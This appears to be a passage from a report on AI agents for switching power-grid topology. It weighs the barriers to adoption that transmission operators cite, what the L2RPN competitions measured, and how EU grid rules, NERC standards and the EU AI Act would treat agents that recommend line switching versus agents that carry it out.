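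| Predicting equipment failures | Low | Ready now |
| Forecasting demand, generation and weather | Moderate | Ready now |
| Managing batteries, solar panels and other distributed resources | High | Ready now |
| Locating faults | High | Emerging |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Future |

"Future" means that the idea is mainly conceptual or in early research, and usually more than three to five years from practical adoption at scale. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Autonomous control gets the worst consequence rating because nobody has time to check a decision before the software carries it out. Jones and colleagues don't regard all automatic action as "future", since the software in the third row of the table can also dispatch resources automatically.

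An L2RPN agent falls between these categories. It acts every five minutes, while the autonomous systems in the workbook act within milliseconds or seconds. A person could check an action in that time, which would make the agent a decision support tool. If the agent switches lines without approval, the top consequence rating seems right, because a wrong layout can cause a cascade after the next fault.

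The workbook also includes a question about what safe state the software would return to if it failed. A forecasting tool may simply return to last year's method. The question is harder to answer for a switching agent, because turning the agent off does not undo its last action. If an agent splits the busbar on the three-line grid and then fails, the 70 MW generator still depends on line 1. A TSO would need a tested way back to the normal layout, or operators who understood the unusual one well enough to take over.

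The laboratory is also preparing to test AI on real equipment. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes a voluntary programme, Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), which can use a full-scale test grid of up to 138 kilovolts. At the programme's first workshop, many vendors and equipment manufacturers acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, has taken part in discussions about what the programme should cover. Huffman reports no test results.

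In its study, NESO lists "automated execution for 95%" of topology actions among the best vendor features, but it doesn't explain whether the software operates switches or only runs the studies. It more likely only runs the studies, because NESO expects a human to remain in the loop and says that nobody has fully integrated these tools with control systems.

### Are these the real reasons?

Interviews are good evidence of what companies have tried and which problems they're willing to discuss, but weaker evidence of what would happen if those problems disappeared. All nine TSOs told NESO that they had a great need for a topology tool, but TSOs with no interest in one may have been less likely to take part. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame immature software than their own habits.

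Cost is the easiest explanation to check. NESO estimates that software which helps operators combine two or three topology actions would save 1–3% of its balancing costs, or up to £75 million a year. Balancing cost £2,506 million in 2023/24, so the low end is about £25 million. An existing vendor service for thermal congestion costs £1–5 million a year. Even the lowest estimate of savings is five times the highest price, before the cost of integration. Full automation would cost £50–100 million, which NESO would recover in eight months to four years if automation saved the same amount each year.

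If those numbers are right, cost alone can't explain why so few TSOs use the software, but the estimated savings may be too high. NESO based its estimate on initial tests of software from the vendor NewGrid in 2020 and 2021. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) states that these tests routinely confirmed the software's recommendations and that one of them saved £425,000. Reaching even £25 million a year would take about 59 savings of that size. NESO also cites $100 million in savings from a vendor's tool at the American grid operator MISO, but doesn't say over what period.

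The NewGrid trial is probably the best evidence that the stated reasons are incomplete. NESO had a tool that worked in its own planning process, yet nearly five years later it still described topology optimisation on its project page as "a wholly manual process". NESO doesn't explain why. The tool may have been too hard to integrate, or staff may have found it easier to continue as before. Interviews with the planners who used it might be more informative than another survey of vendors.

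Habit and caution matter in the wider industry. Roberts (2026) writes in *Why can't utilities innovate?* that every utility wants to be the third to try a new grid technology, so that another company takes the first risks. Quinn Nakayama of the Californian utility PG&E, a guest on the podcast, proposes paying a company to go first. The discussion isn't about AI agents, but the problem would be worse for them because no TSO has publicly gone first.

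Legal liability doesn't appear among the obstacles in NESO's gap analysis or its summary of the TSOs. It may be unimportant, or companies may prefer not to discuss it in a published study. System operators do have an incentive to be cautious, because NESO expects the savings from better layouts to reach consumers through their bills, while the operator would have to answer for a blackout caused by a bad layout. A manager could reasonably reject a tool that saves money on average, even if all the technical problems were solved.

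These explanations call for different remedies. If poor integration is the main obstacle, TSOs should spend money on a shared grid model. If fear of going first is the obstacle, a public trial with agreement on who is responsible for failures would help more. Higher competition scores would not help much in either case.

### What the competitions measured

The competitions partly tested some of the barriers that grid companies name, but they did not test most of the organisational ones. The middle column shows whether each concern is about topology software, machine learning methods or AI in general.

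| Stated barrier | Who raised it, and about what | Did any competition measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal, voltage and stability limits together | NESO, topology software | Thermal limits only |
| Speed on a full-size grid | NESO, topology software | Partly: time limits, but on at most 118 substations |
| Integration with control systems | NESO, topology software | No |
| Interfaces that operators can use | NESO, topology software | No |
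| Fragility when the network changes | NESO, machine learning methods | Partly: line outages and new energy mixes, but no new grid |
| Errors or disturbances in the data | NESO, machine learning methods | Partly: forecast errors, but no measurement errors |
| Several objectives at once | NESO, machine learning methods | Partly: the 2023 Paris region score combined cost, renewables and warnings |
| Cyberattacks | Utility Dive on New York's regulators, AI in general | Partly: attacks on lines, but not on data or software |
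| Decisions that nobody can reconstruct | Wilden, AI in general | No |
| No time for a human check | Jones and colleagues, autonomous control | Partly: alarms in 2021, but with no human to respond |
| A safe state after the software fails | Jones and colleagues, AI in general | No |
| Cost of installation and upkeep | NESO, topology software | No: scores counted the cost of running the grid |
| Reluctance to go first | Roberts, new grid technology | No |

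## What reliability rules and AI law require

None of the main operating rules in Europe or North America forbids software from switching transmission lines by itself. The rules make the grid company responsible for security, whether a person or a program acts. The European Union's AI Act may add duties for the software itself, but it is unclear whether a program that relieves congestion falls under the Act's strictest requirements.

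### European operating rules

The EU's System Operation Guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is binding law despite its name. It requires each transmission system operator (TSO) to keep a contingency list of faults that could endanger its grid. Ordinary contingencies are the loss of a single element, such as a line or a generator. The list also includes some exceptional contingencies, in which one cause, such as a busbar fault, makes several elements fail. The TSO must simulate the listed faults at least every 15 minutes and check whether the grid would stay within its limits.

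The competitions required no such check, so a TSO would have to keep running its own security analysis alongside an agent built for them.

Under the guideline, a grid can still count as being in its normal state if remedial actions would bring it back within limits after any listed fault. But Article 35 requires the TSO to act before a fault if it might not be able to apply a remedy in time, or if the disturbance could spread to other grids. EU law defines a remedial action as a measure that a TSO applies "manually or automatically" to maintain security. A fast agent could therefore lawfully replace some preventive redispatch, but it would have to be far more reliable than the winner of the 2021 contest.

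The contests are stricter than the law in one respect. A TSO need not meet the N-1 criterion if a fault would have only local consequences, unless a member state decides otherwise. On the three-line grid, the split that leaves a 70 MW generator dependent on line 1 might therefore be lawful, although losing the generator could end a contest scenario.

Article 21 requires TSOs to choose effective and economical remedies and to consider the risks each remedy creates, including failures or short circuits caused by topology changes, but most competition agents compare only predicted line loadings. The guideline also requires anyone who works unsupervised on real-time operation to be certified, though it doesn't list decisions that these employees must make personally.

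### North American operating rules

In the United States and much of Canada, grid companies must follow reliability standards written by NERC. At least five parts of these standards would apply to the use of an agent that switches lines.

| Subject | Standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | TOP-001 | Act when the grid exceeds a limit, and end the most dangerous violations within a set time of at most 30 minutes |
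| Real-time assessment | TOP-001 | Evaluate present conditions and conditions after possible faults, at least every 30 minutes |
| Certified operators | PER-003 | Staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate |
| Cyber security | CIP series | Control access, document and test changes, manage risks from suppliers |
| Automatic schemes | PRC-012 | Submit a new scheme to the regional reliability coordinator for review before using it |

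The standard's minimum of one assessment every 30 minutes suits human operators, who change the grid layout only occasionally. A competition agent acts every five minutes, so it could change six substations between assessments. The company would need to check each change before the agent made it, even though the standard doesn't require checks that often.

PER-003 comes closest to banning full autonomy. Software can't hold a NERC certificate, so a company could not let an agent run the control room without a certified operator. It could let the agent switch lines while a certified operator supervises, since the standard doesn't require the operator to approve every action.

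The cyber security rules cover equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. That clearly includes an agent with access to circuit breakers, but probably not a program that suggests tomorrow's layout. Retraining a covered agent would probably count as a software change that the company has to document. At the most critical control centres, the company would also have to test the change first. That test concerns security controls such as passwords and network access, so an agent could pass it and still choose bad layouts.

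North American grids already use automatic switching. NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme covers equipment that detects "predetermined" conditions and responds, for example by disconnecting a generator or reconfiguring part of the grid. A neural network fits this definition badly if the conditions that trigger its actions aren't set in advance. An agent limited to remedies prepared in advance for listed outages fits much better, and a reviewer could examine each remedy before the scheme entered service.

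NERC does not appear hostile to AI. Its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to the US Department of Energy, focus on how AI could support reliability.

### When grid software counts as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply.

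The European Commission published draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. According to the law firm briefing McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), they add the condition that the user must be a "critical entity" designated by its government under a separate directive. A national TSO is an obvious candidate. It is less clear whether a congestion agent is a safety component.

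The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition in July. There are now two ways for a component to qualify:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers them

The provider, meaning whoever develops the system, determines its intended purpose. This gives a vendor some control over the first test. The vendor could truthfully describe the same agent as a way to spend less on redispatch or as a way to stop overloaded lines from sagging and tripping.

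The second test is harder to avoid. The amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation. But the next paragraph removes that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A wrong switching action can black out a town, so calling the agent an optimiser would probably not exclude it.

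### What the Commission's examples imply

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft guidelines, includes neither software that recommends a grid layout nor software that switches lines. The closest examples support different conclusions about how to treat them.

| Example | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
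| Warning a control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act itself |
| Forecasting grid imbalances under human supervision | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Monitoring road traffic and adjusting the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analysing traffic without triggering changes | No | It only provides insights |

The two traffic examples suggest that an agent that switches lines would be high-risk. The electricity examples are less helpful for classifying an agent that only recommends actions. Another electricity example excludes anomaly detection when a human operator checks the results, which is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table.

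The reasoning about outage warnings only partly applies to agents that recommend switching actions. The European Commission points out that a false warning creates no outage. A bad switching recommendation can cause one if the operator follows it, so a recommending agent is riskier than a warning system, even though neither operates the grid itself.

Recital 55 of the 2024 text also describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A provider could therefore make the odd argument that an agent running the grid by itself, handling all congestion, is a normal part of operation and not an added safety component. The test based on the consequences of failure should still cover such an agent.

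The guidelines won't end the uncertainty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The draft also predates the new definition. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

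A TSO can't assume that replacing reinforcement learning with search would avoid the Act. The Omnibus adds a list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and the list includes systems "based on search and optimisation". The list doesn't determine whether a program such as TenneT's GridOptions meets the Act's general definition of AI.

### What high-risk status would require

Most of the duties fall on the provider. A TSO that builds an agent for its own control room is both provider and deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system.

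For risk management, the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from misuse. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set beforehand. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so a TSO could demand at most one failed correction in 5,000 line faults, or something far weaker, but would have to justify its choice. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties compliance to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider might find it hard to defend an agent that never simulated line outages, since published agents already simulate them.

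The rules require the system to be appropriately accurate and the provider to state its level of accuracy in the instructions. The system must also cope with errors in its inputs and resist attempts to manipulate it. Separate rules require training and test data that represent the setting in which the system will operate. Data generated from artificial weather on a 1960s grid layout would be a poor basis for meeting the data requirements.

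High-risk systems must also produce logs automatically, and the provider and the deployer must generally keep them for at least six months. Agents that simulate before they act are well suited to this because their choices are easy to log.

The provision set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and be able to reject or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state. The article does not require a person to approve each action in advance. It does require two people to confirm a match by certain biometric identification systems, so the legislators could have required prior approval for grids but chose not to.

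Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own compliance, without an outside assessor, and national authorities supervise afterwards. The Omnibus does not give the EU's AI Office exclusive authority over these systems, even when they are assistants built on a large language model.

### When the duties start

These duties apply from 2 December 2027, because electricity supply appears in Annex III. They apply later, from 2 August 2028, to AI in products covered by EU product safety laws, such as lifts or medical devices.

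A system already in service on 2 December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and it is not obvious whether a state-owned TSO counts as a public authority.

Under the EU's Omnibus, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but the text does not address retraining. A TSO should retrain its agent as the grid changes. If retraining counts as a significant design change, the TSO would lose the exemption by doing so, which would give it a reason to keep an outdated agent.

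### One system that recommends and one that switches

Suppose a TSO considers two versions of the same agent. The first proposes a busbar split, and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The second carries out the split itself while an operator supervises.

| Question | Recommends | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for grid security? | The grid company | The grid company |
| When can staff check for dangerous outages? | Before approving a proposal | Software must check before each action |
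| What does the certified operator do? | Approves and carries out actions | Supervises and takes over if necessary |
| Do NERC's cyber security rules cover it? | Depends on how soon its advice could affect the grid | Yes |
| Does NERC's review of automatic schemes apply? | No | Possibly |
| Is it high-risk under the AI Act? | Unclear | Probably |
| What must oversight make possible, if it is high-risk? | Rejecting bad advice | Stopping the agent and reversing its actions |

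If both versions are high-risk, the written duties on risk management, accuracy and logging are the same, and the provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The evidence needed to show compliance differs. The TSO has to know how often operators notice bad advice from the recommending version, and whether anyone can intervene in time with the switching version.

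A stop button may not be enough, because the agent's last action stays in place after the agent stops. On the three-line grid, keeping the split leaves a generator dependent on line 1, but undoing it returns that line to 107% of its limit. Neither layout is secure, so a safe stop would also require redispatch. The provider would have to plan for this before the agent made the split.

The legal difference between software that recommends actions and software that takes them can be larger than the practical difference. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds is a weak safeguard.

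### Do the rules hold useful tools back?

The case that they do rests largely on uncertainty. A TSO can't be sure whether its tool is high-risk, and if it is, there are few technical standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected harmonised standards had appeared. That standard covers quality management, so it won't specify how accurate a switching agent must be. The Omnibus acknowledges that delays like these have made compliance "heavier than expected". A cautious company might drop a tool that could save money on redispatch, or spend its budget on documentation instead of testing.

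There is little evidence that the AI Act has delayed grid agents so far. Its high-risk duties have not started, and it doesn't bind grid operators in Britain or North America, where no company has reported using a learned agent in live control either. The operating rules have been in force for years and have not prevented TenneT from using GridOptions. Swissgrid's automatic balancing shows that a transmission system operator can automate some decisions under strict reliability obligations, although Switzerland is outside the EU.

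On the opposite view, regulation could produce the evidence the competitions lack. The Act would require a provider to set a failure threshold before testing, use data that suit the actual grid, and consider how people respond to the software, and no competition did all three. The operating rules can't produce this evidence because they require a secure grid but don't specify how to test an agent that helps run it.

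This second view is more persuasive, but the Act may still produce weak evidence. Providers choose their own thresholds and assess themselves, and they don't have to publish their full test results. A lenient test could meet the Act's documentation requirements without showing much about safety.

The Act also allows trials in real conditions before a system is approved for use, and the Omnibus keeps this option for critical infrastructure. The national authority must approve the provider's trial plan, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An operator can reverse a switching action but can't undo a blackout it has caused, so early trials would probably have to leave the switching to people.

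Such a trial can normally last six months and may be extended by another six. On a grid with 100 line faults a year, six months would bring about 50. Even if the agent handled all of them, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6% per fault, about the rate estimated for the 2021 winner. A live trial could reveal bad data, awkward screens and advice that operators refuse to follow, but large-scale simulation would still be needed to show that failures are rare.
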